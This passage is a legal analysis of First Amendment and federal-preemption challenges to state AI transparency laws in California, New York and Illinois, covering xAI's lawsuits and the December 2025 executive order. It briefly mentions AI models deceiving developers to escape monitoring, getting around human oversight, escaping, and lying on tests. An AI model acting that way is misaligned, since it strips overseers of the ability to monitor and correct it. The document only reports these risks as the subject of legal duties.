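Transformer reports that legal experts worry the case could damage transparency laws across the country even if xAI loses. This could happen because later courts will apply the panel's reasoning to other laws. The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois require broader and more subjective statements than AB 2013 does, so some of their requirements could fail a test that AB 2013 barely passes.

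The panel could affirm narrowly by holding that xAI had not shown what it would have to reveal or why that would harm it. This seems the most likely result, given how little evidence there is and how unsettled the Supreme Court's position is. AB 2013 would stay in force and the case would return to Bernal. SB 53 would gain little protection, because the panel would not have decided which speech test applies to AI disclosures. The next challenger would know to bring specific evidence of its costs and secrets.

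A ruling that *Zauderer* applies would be much better for the states. It would protect requirements to disclose simple facts, such as a model's release date or the languages it supports. It would also help the states defend requirements to report completed safety tests, if the panel did not limit its reasoning to information for consumers. But a developer could accept that AB 2013 is valid and still object that an assessment of catastrophic risk is not purely factual.

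If the panel agreed with Bernal that *Central Hudson* applies, it could still rule for either side. It might give California time to gather evidence, or it might hold that the state should already have produced that evidence and order an injunction protecting xAI. Under the same test, a challenge to SB 53 would focus more on whether the state can prove that publishing safety frameworks helps prevent disasters. SB 53's redaction clause would help the state argue that the law requires no more disclosure than necessary.

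Strict scrutiny would be the most damaging result, though the extent of the damage would depend on the panel's reasons. If the panel held that commercial speech includes little beyond advertising, safety frameworks would almost certainly fall outside the category too, and even confidential incident reports could face strict scrutiny. If it relied instead on AB 2013's requirement that companies speak directly to the public, states could argue that reports to an agency deserve more lenient treatment. They could also argue that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, which would be hard to argue about helping customers compare chatbots. But a court might then ask why the state could not collect the information privately or publish its own warnings. xAI's theory would also threaten laws outside AI. Sokhansanj mentions financial, environmental, and health and safety disclosures.

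A win for xAI on its takings claim would do less harm to the frontier laws, because they let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. A win on vagueness could help developers challenge New York's law. The Second Circuit would not have to follow the Ninth, but if "high-level summary" is too vague, a developer could argue that New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" is no clearer.

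## Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits under the First Amendment

No court has ruled on whether SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 unlawfully compels speech, so any estimate has to rest on cases about other disclosure laws. Those cases favor the states on some duties and developers on others. A court would almost certainly uphold a requirement that developers post a model's release date, but it might well strike down a requirement that they post an outside auditor's criticism of their management.

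The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, sorts transparency mandates into three kinds. According to CDT (2025), courts are likely to be most lenient toward disclosures about regulated conduct, to apply *Zauderer* to factual and uncontroversial statements about products, and to apply heightened scrutiny to "speech about speech." A platform's account of which posts it removes would be the third kind. A safety framework fits none of the three well. It discloses little conduct that the states already regulate, because they set no minimum level of safety. It covers more than products, because it describes a whole company, including models that nobody outside can use. Little of it is about speech, so it doesn't fit the third kind well either.

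### Must a company say that the risk is real?

The broadest objection would apply to every duty that mentions catastrophic risk:

1. The laws make developers speak about catastrophic risk from AI.
2. Experts disagree about that risk.
3. A state may not make a company adopt the state's view of a disputed question.
4. The laws therefore violate the First Amendment.

The first premise is true of most of the duties, and the second is true but imprecise. People disagree about how likely a model that gives expert help with a nerve agent is to cause a disaster, though few deny that it would be dangerous. After the glyphosate and acrylamide rulings, scientific disagreement of that kind can make a warning controversial in the Ninth Circuit. The third premise is a fair summary of the case law, apart from the rare law that survives strict scrutiny. The argument is weakest where it treats speaking about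 a disputed risk as adopting a view of it.

The statutes mostly let developers form their own view of the risk. As AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to assess "whether" a model has capabilities that "could" pose a catastrophic risk, and the mitigations it bases on its own assessments to address the "potential" for such risks. Even in its findings, which no developer has to repeat, the legislature says only that "there is concern" about dangerous capabilities.

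A framework could therefore lawfully call the risk negligible. A developer would give an acceptable answer on thresholds if it wrote that it tests each model's ability to help with biological weapons, that no model has come close to the score at which it would add safeguards, and that it considers a disaster extremely unlikely. A developer that wrote only that the risk is science fiction would not comply, because the statutes define a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and so require procedures even from a developer that doesn't believe in the danger.

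A dismissive framework would be slightly riskier in New York, where a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. In *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no practical effect but could signal that developers are expected to have working procedures.

The ban on misleading statements also limits what a company that doubts catastrophic risk can write. It exempts a statement about that risk only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An attorney general could argue that calling the risk negligible was unreasonable, particularly if the company's own tests suggested otherwise. The reasonableness requirement could therefore give officials more room to apply their own view of the risk than any of the ten topics would.

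Challengers would reply that freedom to disagree does not cure compelled speech. In *X Corp.*, California argued that a platform with no policy on hate speech could say so, but the state still lost. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) similarly argued that the climate laws force businesses either to parrot the state's views or to explain their disagreement. Allon Kedem, an appellate lawyer interviewed for a16z's *AI and the First Amendment*, explained that in the social media rulings, making a company state its policies in the government's language itself changed the company's message.

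The states have a stronger argument than California had in *X Corp.*, because the frontier laws define catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties, dollars of damage and a short list of causes, while defining hate speech requires a contested moral judgment. The law firm Akerman drew the same contrast in an analysis of SB 315 written before the governor signed it, and observed that no one seems to dispute the importance of a policy to mitigate these risks. The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, which is some evidence that legislators did not see it as taking sides in a political dispute.

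But the November climate ruling weakens that answer. SB 261, the climate-risk law, did not require companies to define a word like "racism," yet the Ninth Circuit still objected that it demanded subjective judgments on a politically contested subject. So although the four-step argument is too broad to defeat the frontier laws as a whole, it still seriously threatens the duties that require a conclusion about how dangerous a model is.

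### Frameworks from companies that disagree

Companies' own frameworks suggest how much discretion these topics leave. Several of the best known were published before SB 53 became law, and they differ greatly. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) focused on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and reserved its most serious risk category for models that would uniquely enable a disaster. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) also covered loss of control. It measured that risk partly by how often a model lied on a standard test, and allowed the release of a model that lied in just under half of the cases.

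Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Meta still published a plan for narrower dangers, which did not commit him or the company to any view on human survival. These documents show that companies with very different opinions can describe their procedures for the same kinds of harm, but because the documents were voluntary, they cannot show what SB 53 compels.

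SB 53 would still have required Meta to address a subject it had left out, the law's tenth topic, which is the risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A developer that finds this risk implausible must now explain how it assesses and manages it. This requirement is the best example of the state setting the agenda, although the developer decides what to say.

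In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. This weakens Kedem's objection as it applies to frameworks, because a company can answer the state's questions in a dedicated document and still discuss risk in its own terms everywhere else.

### Plain facts

All frontier developers must publish a few basic facts about each model they release, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. These facts describe a product on the market, and companies normally publish them anyway. Even a judge who held that these disclosures were not commercial speech would struggle to find that the state had forced developers to express a view.

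New York and Illinois also require large developers to file their addresses, owners and contacts. Companies routinely give governments this kind of information. The main uncertainty is what else the agencies will require. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the form must include any other information the agency requires, and Illinois uses nearly the same words. A future form that asked for a company's opinion of AI risk would raise a different First Amendment question.

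California and Illinois require developers to tell safety staff about their whistleblower rights. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Foothills*, the case about notices in day care centers, protects this requirement because a law's existence and contents are not controversial, even when people dislike the policy behind it.

### Publishing the framework

A developer challenging the framework duty would first argue that a framework is not commercial speech, since few customers choose a chatbot based on how its maker guards unreleased weights or organizes its safety committees. Some mitigations also concern speech. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents is deciding what the model will say, so a description of that policy resembles a platform's description of the posts it removes. The climate ruling also helps the developer, because SB 261 required companies to outline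 how they intended to address the risks they disclosed, as Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025) explains, and a framework does much the same for AI.

The states' best reply is that a framework describes what a company does. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the judges in *X Corp.* suggested a state could require platforms to disclose their existing moderation policies. The frontier laws require more, since a developer without a framework must write one. But a state can require a chemical plant to have an emergency plan, and that requirement is not a speech code just because the plan consists of words.

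That reply works better for procedures than for beliefs. In a passage of *X Corp.* quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the court said that recording beliefs in a company's policy does not by itself make them commercial speech. The laws require both procedures, such as "We test for biological risks before release," and statements closer to beliefs, such as "A model becomes dangerous at this score."

Under strict scrutiny, the states could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but they would find it harder to justify making a developer publish its framework instead of filing it with an agency. Their best argument is that publication lets outside researchers, customers and employees notice weak procedures or broken promises that a small state office might miss.

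Both sides could quote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53's findings cite. The report acknowledges that reporting obligations "may compel speech," and it describes the worry that companies can offer transparency instead of real change. A challenger would use that worry to question whether publication prevents any harm. The state could quote the report's conclusion that the industry can still become more open without sacrificing other values.

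The duty to publish a framework will probably survive, at least where it covers developers' procedures. The legal risk is moderate because a court that did not consider the framework commercial speech could accept the state's purpose but still rule that developers must be allowed to file it privately instead of publishing it.

The related duty to explain changes is more vulnerable. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish a "justification" within 30 days, and *X Corp.* treated a company's reasons for its policies as more sensitive than the policies themselves. If a company dropped a safeguard because it decided the danger was exaggerated, it would have to say so publicly. The states could reduce the problem by accepting a short factual reason, such as "new test results," as Oregon did when it defended its drug-price reports.

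Redaction does little to address these objections. LawAI, the institute where Sokhansanj and Arnold work, describes SB 53's redaction clause as a way to protect trade secrets, but the clause has no exception for opinions that a company would rather not disclose.

### Publishing the results of risk assessments

Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took under its framework. The requirement to disclose the results is harder to defend than the requirement to disclose outside evaluators' involvement, because whether an evaluator took part is a fact about the past.

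A challenger would compare these AI disclosures with SB 261's reports on climate risk. Both require a company to publish its conclusions about a future danger on which the public disagrees. JD Supra reported that at oral argument in the climate case, the judges looked for a line between standardized factual data and narratives that depend on judgment. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026), of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, listed risk assessments among the AI disclosures that raise compelled-speech problems.

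Gluck notes that neither California nor New York requires any particular test. Because each company picks its own tests and thresholds, it is hard to argue that the company is repeating the state's opinion, which helps the states defend the framework requirements. But that freedom hurts the states here, because the results are not standardized data like a company's fuel use, and two developers could reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models.

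The states can distinguish the climate ruling on the ground that their laws require a company to summarize an assessment it has already made. The assessment's conclusion is therefore a historical fact, much like a drug maker's past reasons for raising a price. The states can also argue that the summary concerns a particular product at the moment of its release, which links it more closely to a sale than SB 261's reports were. Judge Bernal's reasoning in the xAI case would support this second argument, because a hospital or bank might well want to know what a developer found before relying on a model.

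The third is less certain. The Ninth Circuit objected to predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputations. Ceres, a nonprofit that supports the climate laws, described the blocked disclosures as covering "climate transition risk," which usually means the costs of moving to a low-carbon economy. If the ruling depends on the political character of those forecasts, a state could more easily defend requiring an assessment of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But the court blocked SB 261's reporting duty without keeping a separate duty to report physical dangers, so a state should not rely heavily on this distinction.

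A court might divide the results, letting a state require a company to disclose the number of questions a model answered correctly, but not its opinion that a disaster is unlikely. Illinois has made that division slightly easier. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that developers there must provide the summaries in a machine-readable format to help others verify their claims. That format suits scores and dates better than a discussion of uncertain dangers.

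Even if a state proves a compelling interest, a court could find a less restrictive alternative in SB 53. Developers already send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, so a judge could ask why they should not do the same for released models instead of publishing the information. The state would answer that customers and outside researchers need to see it, but the duty to publish remains highly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, at least in the Ninth Circuit.

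### Confidential reports to the state

An incident report contains the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A challenger would object to having to give the reasons, because this makes the company classify its own conduct in the state's terms. The challenger would cite *NetChoice*, in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to reports on children's safety even though they were confidential.

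Those reports required businesses to predict what might harm children. Most AI incident reports would describe harm that someone has already suffered, and a developer can report a death without giving any opinion about the future of AI. New York further softens the requirement by letting a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

Incident reporting requirements would also have a good chance of surviving strict scrutiny. The state urgently needs to know about incidents, the developer may be the only one that knows, and a few confidential sentences are about as narrow as a reporting duty can be. The state cannot replace these reports with its own warnings, as it could for a chemical it has studied, because it cannot warn anyone about an escaped model until someone reports the escape.

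The requirement to report deceptive models is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the requirements for other incidents. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even when nobody is hurt, if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." Two engineers could read the same logs and disagree about whether they show such an increase. A company could reasonably argue that the state is asking for an opinion, and it risks a fine of up to $1 million if the Attorney General disagrees.

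The regular summaries of risks from internal use are harder to defend than most incident reports. They assess future danger and may concern a model the company does not sell. A court would have trouble calling them commercial speech, so in the Ninth Circuit they would probably face strict scrutiny.

The states' strongest point is that a developer must send a summary of "any" assessment it makes of these risks, whereas the law in *NetChoice* required businesses to create the opinions they reported. But a developer must also have and follow a framework that describes how it assesses internal risks, which reduces the difference. Confidentiality did not exempt the reports in *NetChoice* from strict scrutiny, but it would help these summaries survive it. California limits access to staff with "a specific need to know," and all three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. New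 York's version is slightly less narrow because its office may share the summaries with other government bodies.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

The ban on materially false or misleading statements restricts speech instead of compelling it. It is not limited to advertisements, so it could cover an executive's newspaper essay about catastrophic risk if the executive was speaking for the company.

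Challengers would rely on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military honor. The Court rejected the view that false statements are always unprotected speech. A developer that joined the public debate by writing "our models cannot cause a catastrophe" would argue that officials should not decide whether its opinion was reasonable.

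The states could cite *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had used press releases and letters to defend working conditions in the factories that made its shoes, and the California Supreme Court held that these statements were commercial speech even though they were part of a public controversy. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on it. *Kasky* is therefore useful to California but does not bind federal courts on the First Amendment.

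The state could easily defend penalizing a company that claimed to have run a test it never ran. Penalizing an honest but poorly supported opinion would be harder to defend, because the exemption requires reasonableness as well as good faith. Courts could avoid most of this problem by borrowing from *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case in which the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. Read that way, the ban would probably survive a facial challenge. The remaining risk is that an attorney general would use it against a company's general views.

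### Following the framework

The duty to follow a framework regulates what a company does. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, even though law schools would have to send emails and post notices for the recruiters. The Court treated that speech as incidental to a rule about conduct. A fine for skipping a promised safety test is easier to uphold, because the company can avoid it without saying anything.

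A developer's best response is that the state made it write a promise and then punished it for breaking that promise. This could discourage candor, because a company that describes ambitious plans takes on more legal risk than one that writes vaguely. The problem is real, but it is mainly a reason to doubt that the policy works well, not that it is constitutional. Companies already face government action when they break their published privacy policies, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

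The duty to follow a safety framework would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if a state used it to control a model's answers. Suppose a company promises in its framework that its model will refuse certain questions about viruses, and the state fines the company because the model answered one. The company could argue that the fine restricts the information its model gives users. The state would reply that the company chose the rule. That should usually be enough, though the reply would be weaker if officials had pressed the company to adopt the rule.

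### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires a large developer to let an auditor examine its records and then to publish the auditor's report. A court should treat the two duties separately. Opening records to an inspector is conduct, even if it leads someone else to write a report, but publishing the report is speech, in words the developer did not write.

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls and its compliance with all of Section 10, which includes the ban on misleading statements. On a literal reading, the auditor must therefore consider whether the developer has misled people about catastrophic risk, and the developer must post the auditor's conclusion on its own website.

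The closest Supreme Court precedent for a challenger is *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986). California had ordered a utility to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes four times a year. The Court struck down the order, and the lead opinion said that *Zauderer* does not let a state make a company carry third parties' messages that are biased against it.

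Industry groups have already supplied evidence that the audit calls for opinions. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that Illinois would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Akerman. The law firm Cooley says that AI audits involve complex judgments about model safety and whether safeguards work. It also warns that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit. A company would therefore object strongly to publishing one about itself.

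Illinois can answer that public companies have long had to publish their auditors' opinions, and few people regard that as forced ideology. The developer also chooses its AI auditor, whereas the consumer group in *Pacific Gas* was an opponent of the utility. The developer can publish a reply next to the auditor's report.

The comparison with financial audits is only partly convincing today, because accountants work from detailed standards, while Akerman found no broadly recognized certification standards for AI safety auditors. A finding that a company skipped three of twelve promised tests would still be factual, but a finding that its senior safety staff lacked enough authority would be much closer to an opinion. Illinois will have a better case if the profession develops common standards before the first audits in 2028.

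Illinois would struggle most with narrow tailoring. The developer must already send the redacted report to the state, and the act exempts only the unredacted version from public-records requests. Illinois could therefore post the redacted report itself instead of making the developer do so, which is the less burdensome alternative that the Supreme Court suggested for charity fundraisers in *Riley*. This makes the publication duty highly vulnerable to challenge, but the public would lose very little if a court struck it down.

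### Companies that already publish or support the law

In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice. But a company does not lose its right to stay silent by speaking once. X already had written content rules when it won its case, and a developer that publishes a framework voluntarily could still object to a law that stops it from withdrawing the framework.

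Past publication matters more as evidence. A company that has posted a similar document for years will have trouble showing that the law imposes a heavy burden or makes it say something at odds with its mission. It may also have trouble showing irreparable harm, unless the law requires it to reveal something new. These points help the states most in defending the framework requirements and least in defending the Illinois audit, because companies have no equally established practice of voluntary audits.

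The same finding also gives challengers an argument. If companies already publish frameworks, a judge applying strict scrutiny might ask why the state needs to force them to. The legislature answers that some developers' reports were not consistent or sufficient. California would need examples to support that, and it could look for them by comparing the frameworks that companies published before and after the law took effect.

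A state could similarly use a developer's support for a law against that developer. Akerman reports that Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said Illinois's SB 315 would help set a minimum standard for all the leading developers. Illinois could quote that statement if Anthropic later called the framework duty ideological. The statement would have much less force against another developer, since one company cannot give up a competitor's rights. The first speech challenge is therefore likely to come from a company that never endorsed these laws, or from a trade association.

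### The duties ranked

In this ranking, low exposure means a court would probably uphold the duty under any of the speech tests. High exposure means a well-prepared challenger has roughly an even chance of winning. The audit report ranks just below the risk results because it mainly concerns whether a company kept its promises, which is less controversial than how dangerous its model is.

| Rank | Duty | Exposure | Main reason |
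|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish basic model facts, file ownership details and notify employees of their rights | Very low | These are plain facts that take no side in a dispute |
| 2 | Follow the framework | Low | The duty regulates conduct, and the company chooses the rules |
| 3 | Let an auditor examine records (Illinois) | Low | The developer provides access, and the auditor forms the opinion |
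| 4 | Report critical safety incidents | Low, but moderate for harmless deception by a model | Most reports describe past events that the state may have no other way to discover |
| 5 | Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Low for facts, moderate for opinions | States may punish deception, but "reasonable" could let officials judge a company's views |
| 6 | Send summaries of internal-use assessments | Moderate | They contain opinions unrelated to a sale, but confidentiality makes the duty narrow |
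| 7 | Publish the framework | Moderate | It mostly describes procedures, but the state could collect it privately |
| 8 | Publish a justification for changing the framework | Moderate to high | It requires reasons, which *X Corp.* treated as more sensitive than policies |
| 9 | Publish the audit report and a summary (Illinois) | High | The developer must post someone else's opinions, although the state could post them itself |
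| 10 | Publish the results of catastrophic-risk assessments | High | They are the closest match to the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked |

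## Federal lawsuits and preemption

The federal government can sue a state directly, even if every developer would rather stay on good terms with that state's officials. It might also win a broader order than a developer could. Under *CASA*, an injunction may go no further than needed to give the plaintiff complete relief. If the United States claims that a state has disrupted a national market, a judge could decide that complete relief means stopping enforcement against every developer. The federal government can also change the law, because a valid federal statute or regulation preempts, or displaces, conflicting state law.

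The United States is at a serious disadvantage as a plaintiff because the compelled-speech claim, the most dangerous one for the frontier laws, belongs to developers. The First Amendment protects people and companies from governments, so the United States has no speech rights of its own to assert against California. To raise that claim, the Justice Department would normally have to support a developer's case instead of bringing its own.

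### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The administration's case is that AI is crucial to national security and the economy, that a "patchwork" of excessive state rules threatens to suffocate innovation, and that Congress should create a "minimally burdensome national standard." In the meantime, the order gives federal officials these instructions:

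- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that the Attorney General considers unlawful.
- The Commerce Department must publish an evaluation that lists "onerous" state AI laws.
- Commerce must try to withhold some broadband money from the listed states, and all agencies must look for other grants they could withhold.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
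- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must issue a policy statement arguing that the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts some state AI laws.
- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave child-safety laws alone.

In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), Bullock (2025) concluded that the order's main goal was to eliminate state laws rather than create federal policy. A draft leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion." The signed order mentions neither and criticizes only Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. Bullock therefore lowered his estimate of the likelihood that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable."

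The order's most visible result so far is litigation. In April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first move in court to limit state AI regulation. The Commerce Department's list has no legal force of its own and matters mainly because it identifies states to sue or deny money. The Justice Department also announced a second AI task force in November 2026, but that group coordinates the department's own enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

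### Why the President cannot displace state law alone

The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties are supreme over state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, so it is none of these. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to follow an international court's ruling in favor of Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to make such a rule. That limit also applies to Trump's December 2025 order, which does not claim to preempt anything itself, and to his separate June 2026 order on AI security.

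Congress can displace state law by saying so expressly, by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law, or by passing a law that conflicts with a state's. A conflict exists if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. An agency's regulation can also displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject.

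The order directs the Task Force to look for state laws that existing federal regulations already preempt. Bullock expects it to find few, because state laws have little federal AI regulation to conflict with. He adds that a company facing high costs under a preempted law could sue without the government's help, and he knew of no company that had done so against the best-known state AI laws.

The proposed FCC disclosure standard is the part of the order that most directly threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If the FCC had the authority, it could adopt a short federal form and declare that longer state requirements conflict with it. But Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a supporter of preemption whom Bullock cites, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility." Recent Supreme Court decisions also make it harder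 for agencies to claim major new powers under old statutes.

A court has already rejected an FCC attempt to block state rules on a subject much closer to the agency's usual work. In 2018 the FCC repealed most of its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat traffic equally, and barred states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal but threw out the blanket ban on state rules because the agency could not show that Congress had authorized it.

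The administration's argument for preemption through the FTC is that a state law against algorithmic discrimination can force a model to give false answers, which would deceive consumers. Bullock thinks Colorado's law was bad but finds this argument implausible. The law prohibited only "unlawful" discrimination and did not require any answer to be untrue. A policy statement also cannot ordinarily preempt a state law. The argument applies even less well to the frontier laws, because they do not regulate a model's answers and they forbid developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

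The administration made the same complaint in a proposal in summer 2026. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. A proposal does not bind the states, and even a final rule would need authority from Congress to displace their laws.

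### Withholding grants

Bullock considers the grant conditions the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. They apply mainly to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to expand high-speed internet. The order is intended to withhold the money that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks, estimated at more than $21 billion.

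The administration's justification is that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and the AI applications that depend on them. The connection is hard to see, since requiring Anthropic to publish a safety framework does not make it harder to lay cable. States would argue that Congress set a formula for distributing the money and gave the agency no power to add an unrelated condition. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island accepted a similar argument against the Department of Transportation, which had required states to help enforce immigration law in return for transport grants.

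States would have a harder time suing over the broadband money. The statute exempts the agency's decisions from the usual law on arbitrary agency action, and in suits under the statute, courts may overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock thinks states would still have a decent chance of winning, but he notes that a delay of several years could discourage some from legislating.

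California and New York can afford to lose this money more easily than a small rural state can, so the conditions are more likely to stop other states from copying SB 53 than to make California repeal it. If the conditions did deter other states, they would also weaken the challengers' argument that developers face a growing patchwork of state rules.

### Can the United States sue under the dormant Commerce Clause?

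The order also directs the Task Force to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts have not settled whether the Justice Department can bring that claim without a statute authorizing it. A developer can sue under a federal civil rights law that protects citizens and other "persons," but the United States is not a person under that law, so the government would have to rely on the general power of federal courts to issue injunctions.

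The Department's best precedent is *In re Debs* (1895). The Supreme Court upheld an injunction the federal government had obtained against the leaders of a railroad strike, partly because the government may remove obstructions to interstate commerce. The Department also regularly sues states over preemption, as in its challenge to Arizona's immigration law, which the Supreme Court decided in 2012.

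But a preemption suit enforces something that Congress enacted, and even in *Debs* the Court stressed that Congress had already legislated on interstate railroads. A dormant Commerce Clause suit is based on Congress *not* having acted. Congress may let states burden interstate commerce, so if the President could sue over any burdensome state law, he could attack laws that Congress had deliberately left alone. This is a strong reason to accept the Yale Journal on Regulation essay's view that the Justice Department may not use the dormant Commerce Clause against nondiscriminatory laws. No court has settled the question, and the Department can avoid it by supporting a developer that has its own right to sue.

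Even if the Department is allowed to sue, its claim would be no stronger than a developer's. Bullock expects the frontier laws to survive a Commerce Clause challenge, since a court that struck down the RAISE Act because its safety benefits were doubtful would be replacing the legislature's policy judgment with its own.

### The intervention in Colorado

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law, SB 24-205, took effect. The law covered decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions. Besides its *Pike* claim, the company argued that key terms were too vague, that Colorado was regulating development in other states, and that the law would force it to alter the training of its Grok model in violation of the First Amendment, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

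The Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene on April 24 on a different ground, the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race and sex. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected groups defined by such characteristics, and that the state exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

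The Department may have chosen this ground because it is the easiest to litigate. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General intervene in important private suits over unequal treatment based on race or sex. No similar statute covers Commerce Clause or free-speech claims. That ground also makes the Colorado filing a poor model for challenging SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because those laws do not classify anyone by race or sex.

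On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, without a ruling on the constitutional claims. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, xAI would wait to seek a preliminary injunction until Colorado had adopted final rules for the law or any replacement. In return, the attorney general would not investigate or enforce until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request.

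Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it drops the old approach to "high-risk" AI and focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. The repeal may end much of the case because a court generally cannot rule on a provision that no longer exists. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the digital-rights group EPIC, says that some or all of the claims could become moot. The Department's objections are especially likely to become moot because they concerned the old law's discrimination provisions.

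In October, when Colorado scheduled a hearing on rules for the new law, the suit was still open and enforcement was still paused (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The Department's role in the repeal is easy to overstate, because Polis had long criticized the original law and supported federal preemption partly to get rid of it. Still, other companies may notice that xAI obtained a pause in enforcement without proving any of its claims. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues suggest in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the intervention could encourage more private challenges. California has been less accommodating than Colorado and has defended AB 2013 in two courts.

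### The filing in Minnesota

Minnesota's HF 1606, which targets "nudification" tools, bars companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part the original photo did not show. According to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*, a company can owe up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, even if it did not intend the result. Legislators passed the ban by a combined 197 votes to 1. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts protected speech.

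On August 18, the Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it express a view without becoming a party. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the Department shared Minnesota's goal but objected to how the state had written the law. Federal law on such images applies only when someone acts knowingly and, for images of adults, without consent, and it exempts matters of public concern. Minnesota's law has none of those limits. The Department gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which the state could penalize because its definition of an intimate part can include a breast. It also cited Trump's orders calling for one national standard instead of "50 discordant state ones." It did not ask the judge for an injunction.

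This step was milder than the one in Colorado. The comparison with federal law may help xAI show that Minnesota could have written a narrower ban. But it does not establish preemption, because states may usually go further than a federal law unless Congress has barred it or the two laws conflict.

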